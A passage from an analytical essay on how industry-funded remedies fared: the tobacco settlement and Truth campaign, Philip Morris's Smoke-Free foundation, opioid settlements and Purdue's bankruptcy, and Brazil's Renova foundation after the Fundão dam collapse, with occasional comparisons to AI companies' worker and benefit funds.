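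The foundation had not signed the settlement and feared that it could not enforce the payments itself, but the attorneys general could. In March 2000 Heidi Heitkamp, who chaired their tobacco committee, wrote that the money was due even if the foundation had broken the rules, and that she was ready to enforce payment. RJ Reynolds threatened to end its funding in 2001 but did not follow through. In March 2003 Lorillard asked the settlement's auditor to hold its payment in a disputed account. Vermont's attorney general warned that states would probably take action, and Lorillard paid on the original terms.

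This is an example of Schelling's argument about many creditors. A company that wanted to stop paying would have had to win over dozens of elected attorneys general from both parties, any of whom could go to court. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no equivalent protection, since its own board could cancel the shares.

### Lorillard's lawsuit and the lost $300 million a year

The companies could also use the settlement's restrictions against the foundation, which may not lobby, take part in politics or use its education fund for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company. Lorillard argued that the advertisements broke the last of these rules. In one radio spot, a dog walker rang the company and offered to sell it dog urine as a source of urea, a chemical found in cigarettes.

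The case began in February 2002, and Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the foundation in August 2005, according to Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* (2006). Losing could have shut the foundation down. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in July 2006, but also agreed that tobacco companies may sue the foundation over alleged breaches of the settlement, according to FindLaw (2006). The foundation won the right to criticize its funders harshly, but only after four years of legal bills and uncertainty.

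By then the foundation had lost most of its income, though no rule had been broken. The companies stopped paying it $300 million a year when their share of the market fell below 99.05%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Smoking Campaign at Issue*. Their share was then between 92% and 93%.

The major companies had 99.6% of the market in 1997, so losing a little over half a percentage point was enough to end the payments. The settlement itself raised their costs and prices, which helped cheaper rivals grow. The arbiter's finding about lost market share therefore also helps explain why the foundation lost its money, because its funding depended on those companies keeping nearly all of the market while it tried to reduce their sales.

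Spending on the truth campaign fell from nearly $113 million in 2001 to $62 million in the year the large payments stopped, according to Adweek's *Legacy Seeks Out New Backing For Campaign*. The foundation survived because it had saved. Youth Today described it as bringing in twice as much as it spent and investing the rest in stocks, bonds and property. Some people criticised this because they wanted the money spent on teenagers at once, but without the savings the organisation might have closed with the campaign. It still works on tobacco more than 20 years later.

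### Did the truth campaign reduce smoking?

The best-known estimate comes from Matthew Farrelly and colleagues in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between truth Antismoking Ads and Youth* (2005). They used surveys of about 50,000 students each spring from 1997 to 2002 and compared those exposed to different amounts of the advertising. Smoking among all students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The researchers credited the campaign with about 22% of that drop, or roughly 1.6 percentage points.

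Smoking was already declining before the campaign, and other factors, including the price increases, also reduced it. The decline sped up after the launch, from 3.2% a year to 6.8%, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews studies. A later study by Farrelly's group followed the same people over time and estimated that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004, as reported in *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*.

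Healton co-wrote the 2005 paper, and the foundation paid for much of this research. That is a reason for some caution, as industry funding is for studies of passive smoking. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no link between seeing the advertisements at 18 and starting to smoke one or two years later. However, it covers years when the campaign was much smaller, and it leaves out any effect on younger teenagers, the main audience. The paper suggests that the effect may have been real but short-lived.

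Florida provides a rough test of that idea, because the state ran its own truth campaign before the national one and later ended it. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal et al., 2010) found that smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds was still falling in the first survey after the campaign ended. By the second survey, in 2006, it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. Because there are always new teenagers, an effective campaign may need permanent funding, and a fund with five guaranteed payments is poorly suited to providing it.

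Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", at about the same time, which unintentionally allowed a comparison. Healton testified that, in the foundation's survey, teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris campaign had 23% higher odds of intending to smoke in the next year. They were also less likely to want cigarette companies to go out of business. Philip Morris objected that the survey had missed some of its advertisements and weighted the answers wrongly, but it never shared its own results with the foundation. The campaign went off the air soon after the findings became public.

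Teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may have been more likely to remember the advertisements, so the survey can't show that the company's campaign encouraged smoking. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, a later study that followed the same young people, was more favorable to Philip Morris. It found that the company's campaign strengthened antismoking beliefs among teenagers at low risk, but not among those at high risk, while the Truth campaign strengthened them in both groups. This result fits the difference in who controlled the campaigns, because a company was unlikely to pay for advertisements that made teenagers distrust it.

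### The growers' trust

Tobacco farmers faced a different loss, because companies would buy less leaf if Americans smoked less. In 1999 the four companies agreed to pay $5.15 billion over 12 years into a trust for growers in 14 states, separate from the money for state governments. The trust is the closest the tobacco industry came to a fund for displaced workers.

The trust could use official records of who had suffered losses, which AI companies' worker funds lack. Under a federal programme dating from the 1930s, the government set quotas for how much tobacco each farm could sell, so its records showed who held a quota, who grew the crop and how much each had lost when quotas fell. State bodies could divide the money by formula, and eligible growers did not have to prove which company or smoker had caused their loss. No comparable register exists for translators or junior programmers.

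The agreement also let the companies reduce their payments if a government required them to make other payments that benefited growers. In October 2004 Congress abolished the quota system and ordered a buyout of about $10 billion, financed by a charge on tobacco manufacturers and importers. Quota owners were due $7 for each pound of quota and growers $3, spread over ten years.

The companies then stopped paying into the trust and asked for money back. A North Carolina judge agreed with them, but the state's Supreme Court reversed in 2005 and held that they still owed the 2004 payments. After that the trust's payments ended. The original schedule would have delivered about $2.6 billion by the end of 2004, half of the announced total.

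Growers gained from the exchange, since the buyout was worth roughly twice the whole trust and did not depend on the companies' goodwill. But taxpayers gained nothing from the earlier promise, because the companies had arranged for a compulsory payment to replace the voluntary one. The main settlement had a similar clause for federal tobacco laws passed before December 2002, with a dollar-for-dollar reduction in payments to the states. An AI company could write the same term into a worker fund, which would then pay out less than announced if Congress taxed the industry to help the same workers.

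Some states also used their own settlement money for farming communities. Kentucky has received nearly $3 billion, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* (2026), and set aside about half of it for agricultural development.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The settlement and Kessler's ruling did not bind Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States. In 2017 it promised $80 million a year for 12 years to a new research body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, according to *Heated tobacco products*. The company was expanding its sales of devices that heat tobacco without burning it. The foundation's work centred on "harm reduction", the idea that smokers who cannot quit should switch to less dangerous products.

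The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, was a former World Health Organization official. Legg and colleagues point out that before taking the job, he had warned that "academic naivete about tobacco companies' intentions is no longer excusable". Yach maintained that the foundation's certificate of incorporation and bylaws met the criteria that public health scholars had proposed for accepting tobacco money, including transparency and an independent research agenda. Joanna Cohen, the criteria's lead author, disagreed.

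Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019), in *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, examined the documents and found multiple loopholes, especially on conflicts of interest. Their more basic objection was that the company had negotiated privately with Yach over the foundation's purpose and leadership before it existed, so no later rule about grants could make it independent. The same objection applies to an AI company that sets up a fund, picks its first chief executive and then steps back.

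The commitment weakened in September 2020, when the two sides rewrote their agreement. The foundation was originally meant to be free from the company's direct or indirect "influence". The new wording ruled out only "improper influence" and let the foundation exchange information with the company to advance its purpose, according to BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021). The company also cut its yearly payments by more than half, to $35 million starting in 2022. Both changes needed the foundation's consent, which it gave. The foundation was Schelling's friendly third party, and it had good reason to accept less money rather than fight its only large donor.

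The foundation's early spending also raised doubts about its purpose. Its 2019 tax return showed that almost a third of an $80 million budget went on salaries, public relations and legal fees. Many of the grants paid for publicity or advocacy instead of scientific research, according to the same *BMJ* article. A former employee sued, alleging that the foundation did the industry's bidding. The foundation asked the court to dismiss the case and then settled in June 2021, so no judge decided whether the allegation was true.

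Legg and colleagues followed the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 documents and other items. The original agreement made the foundation's funding conditional on work about harm reduction, and its published research stayed within that field. Some papers blamed smoking on individual habits, or criticised taxes and bans. In 2020 a journal ran a special issue of nine articles about the international tobacco control treaty, all written by the foundation's staff or grantees. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to every article because of doubts about the editing.

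Legg and colleagues did not claim that anyone at the foundation intended to help the industry. They accepted that newer products might have a role in reducing smoking, but argued that their makers should not shape the science. The distinction matters because a smoker who switches completely to a less harmful product may benefit regardless of who paid for the research. The critics have interests as well. Several people who wrote the *BMJ* article worked on grants from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns against tobacco, and one was a paid consultant in lawsuits against the industry. But anyone can read the contract and see the change from "influence" to "improper influence".

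Many institutions refused to deal with the foundation. The deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada ruled out working with it in January 2018. A year later the head of the World Health Organization rejected its offer to collaborate and urged governments to do the same, according to *Public health round-up*. The boycott shows that a funder cannot restore its reputation simply by promising more money. It also kept nearly a billion dollars of promised research money away from some of the people best qualified to use it.

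In 2023 Philip Morris International made a final grant of $122.5 million and ended the agreement. Under the reduced schedule, the foundation would have received $210 million from 2024 to 2029, so it accepted less than 60% of that sum in return for independence from the company. In total, it received less than half of the $960 million the company had first promised.

The foundation appointed a new president, Clifford Douglas, a lawyer with a long career in tobacco control. In 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and adopted a policy against taking money from the tobacco industry. It continues to support research on quitting and harm reduction, and helps farmers in Malawi move away from tobacco. The company can no longer punish it by cutting a payment, so it is more independent than it was under the pledge. But it still depends on the company's last grant, and critics can fairly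 doubt whether staff and grantees chosen in the earlier years will ask very different questions.

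## Opioids: company gifts, court settlements and Purdue's bankruptcy

Opioid makers gave money to doctors, patient groups and universities for years before any court made them pay for addiction. Like tobacco companies, they made these gifts while still selling the product. More than 900,000 Americans have died from opioid overdoses since 1999, according to Associated Press (2026). Prescription painkillers drove the deaths at first, followed by heroin and then fentanyl.

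### Money for pain groups and medical education

Purdue Pharma launched its painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Over roughly the next six years, it paid for more than 20,000 educational programmes about pain, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Many of these programmes rightly taught that doctors were leaving patients in needless pain. But Purdue was also training its sales staff to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was below 1%. In 2007 it pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the dangers of its opioids.

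Drug companies also paid groups that spoke for patients. The American Pain Foundation got about 90% of its $5 million income in 2010 from makers of drugs and medical devices, and closed in 2012 as senators began to investigate it. Senator Claire McCaskill reported in 2018 that five opioid makers had given nearly $9 million to 14 advocacy groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017, and more than $1.6 million to doctors affiliated with those groups. Purdue gave the most. The largest recipient, the U.S. Pain Foundation, got about $2.9 million, mostly from Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray.

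McCaskill's staff found that many of the groups had played down the risk of addiction or lobbied against limits on prescribing. Associated Press' *Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic* (2018) reports that some of the companies replied that they had set no conditions on the money and had not made anyone promote their drugs. Both accounts can be true, because a company can help a group that already agrees with it reach more people without telling it what to say.

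Lin and colleagues (2017, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) studied the organisations that commented on a federal guideline advising doctors to prescribe fewer opioids. Those funded by opioid makers opposed it more often than those without industry funding. This is better evidence than a list of payments, but it is still a correlation, with the same ambiguity as the reviews of passive smoking.

### The Sackler gifts

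Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, gave about $19 million to the National Academy of Sciences between 2000 and 2017. The Academy is part of the National Academies, which advise the White House and Congress. According to *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*, a New York Times article reprinted by Artdaily, the institution also appointed people with financial ties to Purdue to its committees. In 2011, one of its reports estimated that 100 million Americans had chronic pain. A later federal estimate was about 50 million, but drug companies had already used the higher figure to promote their products.

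The gifts, the ties and the inflated number are all on record, but nobody has shown that the gifts produced the number. In its *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023), the institution denied using the Sackler money for its advisory studies. Lisa Bero, who had compared the reviews of passive smoking, argued that taking the money while advising the government was a conflict of interest under "almost any conflict-of-interest policy I've ever seen" (CU Anschutz, *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises on Opioid Policy*, 2023). Her argument doesn't depend on proof of influence. Readers who learn of an undisclosed conflict have reason to doubt the advice even if the advisers were scrupulous.

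The Academy froze the funds in 2019 but did not ask a court for permission to repurpose them until 2024, after more than 75 members had protested.

Tufts University, another recipient, went further and hired Donald Stern, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. Stern reported in 2019 that Purdue and Sackler money had not materially affected the university's teaching or research, but that Purdue had meant to use the relationship for its own ends and had occasionally succeeded. In one case, staff decided against assigning new medical students a book that criticised Purdue, partly out of concern for the donors. The gifts influenced that decision without anyone giving an instruction, and this came to light only because an investigator had access to the emails.

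Some of Purdue's voluntary donations clearly did good. In 2018 it gave $3.4 million to Harm Reduction Therapeutics, a nonprofit developing a cheap naloxone nasal spray to reverse opioid overdoses. US regulators approved the spray for over-the-counter sale in 2023. The recipient did not advise the government on opioids, and anyone could check whether the product worked. The grant equaled about 0.2% of OxyContin's 2017 sales, which were roughly $1.7 billion.

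### The national settlements

Thousands of states, counties and cities sued the companies that made, shipped and dispensed the pills. In 2021 the three largest American drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion within nine years and to stop selling opioids in the United States. The amounts depended on how many governments joined and gave up their own lawsuits, and nearly all did. Other manufacturers and the big pharmacy chains settled later, which brought the total to nearly $60 billion, according to OpioidSettlementTracker.com's *Methodology* (2026).

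The lawyers who negotiated these deals had watched states spend the tobacco money on other things. They therefore required governments to spend at least 85% of the money from the distributors and Johnson & Johnson on "opioid remediation", and at least 70% on future remediation. A state that receives $100 million must put at least $70 million into new work on the epidemic. It can use up to $15 million to repay itself for past spending on the epidemic, and up to $15 million for anything else, such as roads.

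Enforcement is much weaker than the rule. The agreements require a government to report only the money it spends on purposes other than remediation, so a county that buys police cameras and regards them as remediation has nothing to report. The agreements list many approved uses, including nine recommended "core strategies", but the list is not exhaustive. The companies have little reason to object, because they owe the same amount whatever a county buys. They do benefit from having the payments labelled as remediation, since American tax law generally lets a company deduct money it pays to repair harm but not money it pays as a fine.

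Some states require more than the agreements do. Missouri publishes an annual report on its spending, but CBS News reported that Michigan was not tracking how its local governments would use more than $700 million. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026), a journalist's study of oversight in New York and elsewhere, describes a windfall with "only loose spending suggestions rather than strict requirements" and no obvious watchdog.

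### What governments have bought

Journalists have done much of the checking. KFF Health News, a health policy newsroom, worked with Johns Hopkins University and the addiction nonprofit Shatterproof to collect public records on about 17,500 uses of the money in 2025. State and local governments spent or committed about $3.7 billion that year, according to *Dubious Buys Raise Alarm Over Local Control of Opioid Cash* (Pattani, 2026).

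Large amounts went to treatment, recovery housing and similar work. Connecticut put $58.6 million into a programme restricted to people with a verified substance use disorder. It gives them a rental voucher, a case manager and help with costs such as a security deposit. Jason Fazekas, who had been addicted to heroin for decades, moved into a flat through the programme in September 2026 and reached nine months of recovery in October (Pattani, 2026, *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness*). One success does not prove that the programme works, but stable housing helps people stay in treatment.

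Some local governments spent settlement money in questionable ways. Camden, New Jersey, spent $150,000 on street lighting. Carmel, Indiana, spent $130,000 on surveillance cameras, and a county in West Virginia spent $36,200 on a pickleball court. Mullens, West Virginia, used at least $84,000 for insurance, utilities, vehicle repairs and other ordinary expenses. These four uses total about $400,000, or roughly 0.01% of the year's settlement spending, so they are weak evidence of how the money was typically spent.

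Two other kinds of diversion involve much more money. Louisiana gives its sheriffs 20% of its settlement cash, and *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) found that millions went on law enforcement gear and police technology. Governments can also use settlement money for something taxpayers already fund. Next year, Washington, D.C., plans to use its settlement money instead of its general budget to cover part of its bill for Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) reported that the city's own advisory commission was alarmed.

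A city can substitute settlement money for its own spending and still comply with the 85% rule. If it spends $10 million of settlement money on treatment it already provided and moves the $10 million it saved to schools, patients get no additional treatment. To detect this, an auditor would have to know what the city would have spent without the settlement. Budget officials can reasonably argue that cutting treatment would be worse, especially when federal funding is shrinking.

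Even so, the opioid settlements have probably done better than the tobacco settlements, from which states spent only about 3% of the revenue on prevention. The opioid figure is far higher, though uncertain because governments do not have to itemise their spending. Two of the nine core strategies, syringe services and care for babies exposed to drugs in the womb, still received less than 1% each in 2025.

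It is too early to say how many lives the money has saved. Maine's overdose deaths have fallen steadily for several years. But Central Maine reported that many of the state's local governments had not spent their shares as of March 2026, so the settlement can't be the main reason for the decline.

Local officials control nearly half the settlement money nationwide. They know their communities but often have no background in addiction policy, and companies with something to sell pursue them. Elizabeth Burke Beaty, who runs a recovery centre in New Jersey, told Pattani that the settlement should be run "by the people who've lost everything".

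### Purdue's first plan and the Supreme Court

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. Members of the Sackler family had received $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, although nearly half of that went to taxes they paid on its behalf. Shavell's model treats an injurer's assets as given, but owners can make a company judgment-proof by paying themselves before claims arrive.

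Under the plan that a bankruptcy judge approved in 2021, the Sackler family would pay more than $4 billion. The family later raised that to as much as $6 billion to win over states that had objected. In return, nobody could sue the Sacklers over Purdue's opioids, not even victims who had voted against the plan, although the Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that bargain by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*. Bankruptcy law lists what a reorganisation plan may contain and ends the list with "any other appropriate provision". Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the earlier items all concern the bankrupt company's own rights and debts, so the last phrase did not allow a plan to protect other people against claimants who had not agreed. He added that bankrupt debtors must normally give up almost everything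 they own and still cannot escape debts for fraud, whereas the Sacklers wanted wider protection while giving up less.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ruling would hurt the victims. If everyone could sue, the first few to win might take all the money. The family had agreed to pay in exchange for being released from lawsuits, and without that bargain there might be no settlement.

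Kavanaugh was only partly right. The family offered more money, and over 99% of the creditors who voted supported a new plan. But individual victims lost some of what they would have received under the first plan.

### The replacement plan

A judge approved the new plan in November 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026. It provides about $7.4 billion in cash, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Purdue's own lawyers at Davis Polk. The Sacklers owe $6.5 billion to $7 billion of this over 15 years and paid the first $1.5 billion on May 1. Claimants can now choose whether to release the family from liability. Those who refuse get a smaller payment but keep the right to sue. A temporary ban on such lawsuits ended the day the plan took effect, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026).

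Spreading the payments over years reduces their cost to the Sacklers. If the family pays the remaining $5 billion in 15 equal yearly instalments of $333 million and money earns 5% a year, those instalments are worth about $3.5 billion today, which makes the whole contribution worth about $5 billion. Its actual value is somewhat higher because the largest payments come early. A congressional committee put the family's fortune at $11 billion in 2021. If the Sacklers still have that much and earn 5% a year on what remains after the first payment, they will make $475 million a year before tax, more than the average instalment.

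A federal court sentenced Purdue in April 2026 to about $5.5 billion in criminal penalties. The Justice Department had agreed years earlier to collect only $225 million of that amount, so that Purdue could pay other creditors.

### Which victims get money

Individual victims will receive up to $865 million, about 12% of Purdue's settlement and a little over 1% of all opioid settlements combined. No other opioid settlement sets aside nearly as much for individuals. *Purdue Settlement Leaves Opioid Victims Behind*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Philadelphia Inquirer, traced how the terms changed between Purdue's two bankruptcy plans.

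| Term | First plan (2021) | Replacement plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest payment | $3,500 | About $8,000 |
| Highest payment | $48,000 | About $16,000 |
| Proof that the victim took a Purdue drug | Records, or a sworn statement for the lowest payment | Records only |
| Teenagers who bought the pills on the street | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Right to sue the Sacklers | None | Kept by those who don't release them |

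Nearly 140,000 people filed claims by the 2021 deadline, using a form that required no detailed documents. Almost four years later, the trust's administrator gave claimants 60 days to provide records showing that Purdue had made the pills. About 63,000 responded with evidence. Judge Sean Lane has since dismissed most of the other claims, including nearly all of a batch of 57,000, according to Reuters' *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* (2026).

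Pharmacies and doctors often destroy records after a few years, and a doctor's notes usually name the drug but not its manufacturer. Tammy Blanton took opioids for decades and died in 2017. Her daughter could not prove that Purdue, rather than a generic competitor, had made her mother's morphine and oxycodone. Another claimant found out why his claim was rejected on page 3,024 of a 17,101-page attachment.

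Because the pool is fixed, the stricter rule moved money from victims without records to victims with them, without saving the Sacklers anything. If lawyers and running costs take $100 million, the remaining $765 million would give 63,000 people about $12,100 each, or all 140,000 about $5,500 each. Edward Neiger, a lawyer for about 30,000 victims, told Reuters that other parties in the talks had insisted on the kind of proof a lawsuit requires, and that the alternative was to "blow up the settlement". Lane called the requirement "an exceedingly low bar". But other big bankruptcies, including that of the Boy Scouts, accepted sworn statements about harm from long ago.

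Claimants also have to pay their lawyers. Neiger's firm and its partner signed up clients for fees of up to 40% of their awards. A 40% fee would reduce an $8,000 payment to $4,800.

The trust received about $815 million on May 1. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published how many people it had paid. If an AI company ever compensated users for injuries, the best evidence would be in its own chat logs, so victims' chances of being paid would depend on whether the company had kept those logs.

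### Knoa Pharma and the problem of continued sales

Purdue no longer exists. Its business passed to Knoa Pharma, which still sells opioids but gives any surplus to governments to spend on abatement. Some press reports call Knoa a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but it has no private shareholders to compete with its mission. A nonprofit called the Knoa Foundation owns all of it, and the states chose its board. Knoa has to supply overdose and addiction medicines at no profit. An independent monitor enforces limits on its opioid business, and Knoa may not lobby or advertise opioids, according to Particle.news' *Purdue Pharma Shuts Down as $7.4 Billion Opioid Settlement Takes Effect*.

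The break with Purdue was less complete among the staff. BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* (2026) reported that Knoa's interim chief executive, Marc Kesselman, had been Purdue's general counsel. He joined Purdue in 2018, long after the worst of the marketing. In June 2026 Knoa was looking for partners to develop drugs for bladder disorders, cancer and other conditions. Those drugs may be useful, but they have little to do with opioids.

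When Purdue first proposed a company of this kind, about half the state attorneys general objected that governments should not depend on an opioid business for money. The states that receive Knoa's surplus also license doctors and police prescribing, so a state that needs the money has a reason to regulate opioid sales less strictly.

Closing the business would also have had drawbacks. Some patients in severe pain need these drugs, and generic manufacturers would have taken over most of the sales and kept the profits. Selling to another drug company would have raised cash for victims but given the new owner a strong incentive to promote OxyContin. The states also depend little on the business. Purdue's first payment was about $900 million, compared with at least $6.5 billion from the Sacklers, so most of the money comes from profits the family has already taken.

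Remedies financed by past profits avoid the conflict. The distributors' payments do not rise with the number of pills they ship, whereas the tobacco companies' payments fall when people stop smoking. But a fixed debt still depends on the payer staying solvent. Mallinckrodt, a large maker of generic opioids, left bankruptcy in 2022 owing victims and governments about $1.7 billion over eight years. It went bankrupt again in 2023 and cut $1 billion from that sum.

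AI worker funds that hold a developer's shares face a version of Knoa's problem. Those shares may rise as employers replace staff, so a fund's managers, and any government that comes to rely on the fund, would have a financial reason to welcome faster automation. A fund could weaken that incentive by selling its shares on a fixed schedule.

### How the sums compare with the harm

Economists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that opioid addiction and fatal overdoses cost the United States $1.02 trillion in 2017. Most of that is the value they placed on lost lives and on lower quality of life for people with addictions. Settlement money cannot replace those, so the table also shows narrower measures of cost, each compared with the $3.7 billion that governments spent or committed in 2025.

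| Cost counted | Amount in 2017 | Adequacy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $1,020 billion | 0.004 |
| Health care, criminal justice and lost work | About $142 billion | 0.03 |
| Health care only | About $35 billion | 0.11 |

Prices have risen since 2017, so the true ratios are probably even lower. The whole $60 billion would cover about three weeks of the full cost. The companies can fairly say they did not cause all of that cost, since drug traffickers supply most of the fentanyl that now kills people. If the companies were responsible for a tenth of the full cost, the ratio would be about 0.04.

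## Mining: a dam collapse, a fund that owned a mine, and unsecured clean-up promises

Opioid victims and governments get paid only while the companies that owe them money stay solvent. Mining carries the same risk for longer, because a mine can pollute a river for decades after it stops earning money. Brazil, Papua New Guinea and the United States each tried a different way to ensure the money would be available.

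### The Fundão dam and the Renova Foundation

On November 5, 2015, a dam holding back iron-ore waste collapsed near Mariana, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The mud killed 19 people, buried the village of Bento Rodrigues and travelled more than 600 kilometres down the Doce river system to the Atlantic. The dam belonged to Samarco, a 50-50 joint venture between the mining companies Vale and BHP.

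In March 2016 the three companies signed an agreement with Brazil's federal government and the states of Minas Gerais and Espírito Santo. They agreed to finance a private foundation, Renova, to rebuild the villages, restore the river and compensate the people affected. The governments expected this to cost about R$20 billion over 15 years. According to Samarco's *Renova Foundation*, the company would pay R$4.4 billion by 2018 and then a yearly amount based on the work planned.

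Samarco could not have kept that promise alone. The collapse shut its mine for five years, a case of wrong-way risk, and in 2021 the company asked a court for protection from its creditors. Payments continued because Vale and BHP had each agreed to cover half of whatever Samarco failed to pay.

The companies also chose six of Renova's seven governors. An outside committee of public agencies, known as CIF, reviewed the foundation's plans. Samarco described the committee's job as commenting and making suggestions, but the agreement also let it validate Renova's programmes.

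Federal prosecutors objected that nobody had consulted the victims, and in May 2016 they sued the companies for R$155 billion. A second agreement in June 2018 gave affected communities a vote in the foundation's governing bodies, which Renova Foundation's *Participating Parties* describes as "effective participation in decisions". The communities received two of the nine seats on the board, and the companies kept six, enough to outvote everyone else.

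### Complaints about Renova

Renova had to work out who had lost what along hundreds of kilometres of river. It sent CIF more than 33,000 registrations covering more than 96,000 people, according to Caminhos da Reparação's *First steps*. In Mariana itself, the first compensation agreements, with 83 families, were approved only in July 2019, more than three and a half years after the collapse.

The Renova Foundation said it would have contributed R$36 billion by the end of 2023. Federal prosecutors replied that no independent external audit had confirmed the spending, the journalist Maurício Angelo reported. State prosecutors in Minas Gerais rejected Renova's accounts four times. According to Observatório da Mineração's *Minas Gerais Public Prosecutor’s Office rejects Renova Foundation accounts*, the prosecutors complained that Renova had not sent the ledger needed to check its financial statements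 and had set aside nothing for about R$4.5 billion of pending lawsuits. They also objected to R$17.4 million of advertising they considered misleading. This was only about 0.05% of the R$36 billion, so the missing ledger was the more serious complaint.

Some recipients also felt bullied. In a recording from January 2021, a lawyer for Renova demanded that residents apologise for a peaceful protest or risk losing their payments, according to Mongabay's *Throw them overboard* (2021). Residents would have had little reason to fear that threat if they had held a secure right to payment.

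In 2020 a federal judge approved a simplified compensation system that paid a fixed sum for each type of work and reached people who lacked formal records. In return, claimants had to give up further claims. Prosecutors and public defenders called the compensation "ridiculously low" and alleged that the foundation had colluded with the judge. The system may have both made it easier for fishermen without receipts to get compensation and let the companies close cases cheaply.

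In 2021 the Minas Gerais prosecutors asked a court to dissolve Renova and order the companies to pay R$10 billion in moral damages. They accused the foundation of abandoning its purpose and disregarding technical studies that CIF had commissioned or approved, according to Observatório da Mineração's *Brazil prosecutors request the extinction of Renova Foundation*. Melendi and Lopo's *A Fundação Renova como forma corporativa* (2021) analyses the foundation as part of the companies' strategy for managing the crisis.

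Company control probably does not explain every delay, since dozens of public bodies had a say in the work and rebuilding a village takes years under any management. But in September 2022, *Análise do Relatório Pericial da Fase Complementar* (2022), a review by the Brazilian research institution FGV, was still assessing proposals to reorganise Renova's internal management.

### The 2024 agreement

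On October 25, 2024, the companies and the Brazilian authorities signed a new agreement worth about R$170 billion (roughly $30 billion). Brazil's Supreme Court approved it the next month. The agreement closed Renova and divided the money differently.

| Part of the agreement | Amount | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending the companies counted as already done | R$38 billion | Mostly Renova |
| Payments over 20 years | R$100 billion | Mainly federal, state and local governments |
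| Remaining compensation, resettlement and clean-up | R$32 billion | Samarco |

More than a fifth of the announced total was therefore old spending, most of it by a foundation whose accounts prosecutors had refused to accept. The payments to governments rise with inflation, but delay still reduces their value. If the companies pay R$5 billion a year and money earns 5% a year above inflation, the R$100 billion is worth about R$62 billion at signing. On those assumptions, the new money is worth at most R$94 billion, or 55% of the announced total.

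Governments now control most of the new money, which makes the remedy more independent than Renova was. The agreement also assigns money to particular purposes, unlike the American tobacco settlement. But Samarco, which owned the dam, took over individual compensation and now handles claims from the people it harmed. It offered R$35,000 to many people who had struggled to prove their losses, and R$95,000 to fishermen and small farmers. Those who accepted had to give up other claims.

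### The English lawsuit

Victims who distrusted the Brazilian process could also sue in England, because BHP had a parent company there at the time of the collapse. They did so in 2018. A judge threw the case out in 2020, but the Court of Appeal revived it in 2022, and the trial opened on October 21, 2024, four days before the signing in Brazil. The timing suggests that the English case put pressure on the companies, though the Brazilian talks had already lasted years.

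In November 2025 the High Court in London found BHP liable under Brazilian law. It held that BHP was responsible as a polluter regardless of fault, and had also been negligent because the risk of collapse was foreseeable. The court also upheld the releases many claimants had signed when they accepted compensation in Brazil, which reduces what BHP might owe. BHP said it would appeal.

The ruling has not yet led to any payments, and the court still has to hold a trial on damages. The claimants' lawyers have spent much of 2026 fighting one another. Two investment firms that finance lawsuits are backing rival law firms for control of the £36 billion claim (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026, *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*). A judge blocked a committee of claimants from replacing their current firm, Pogust Goodhead, and the committee sought permission to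 appeal (Law360, *BHP Claimants Challenge Bar On Replacing Pogust With BGI*). In November the Court of Appeal agreed to decide who may represent the 442,000 people affected (Parreiras, 2026, *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos*).

The claim averages about £81,000 per person, although the group also includes municipalities and businesses with much larger losses. The R$35,000 payment in Brazil is worth about £5,000. Families therefore had to choose between a small payment soon and a larger one that might come after years of litigation, with lawyers and investors taking a share, and poorer families were less able to wait.

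Criminal cases have been just as slow. A Brazilian appeals court convicted Samarco and three former managers in 2026, almost 11 years after the collapse. Vale and BHP remain acquitted, according to *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (Fonseca, 2026).

### BHP's gift of the Ok Tedi mine

BHP had already tried a very different remedy in 2002, when it gave its 52% stake in Ok Tedi, a copper and gold mine in Papua New Guinea, to a development fund. That fund is the closest precedent for the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which also get most of their money from shares in the companies whose harms they might repair.

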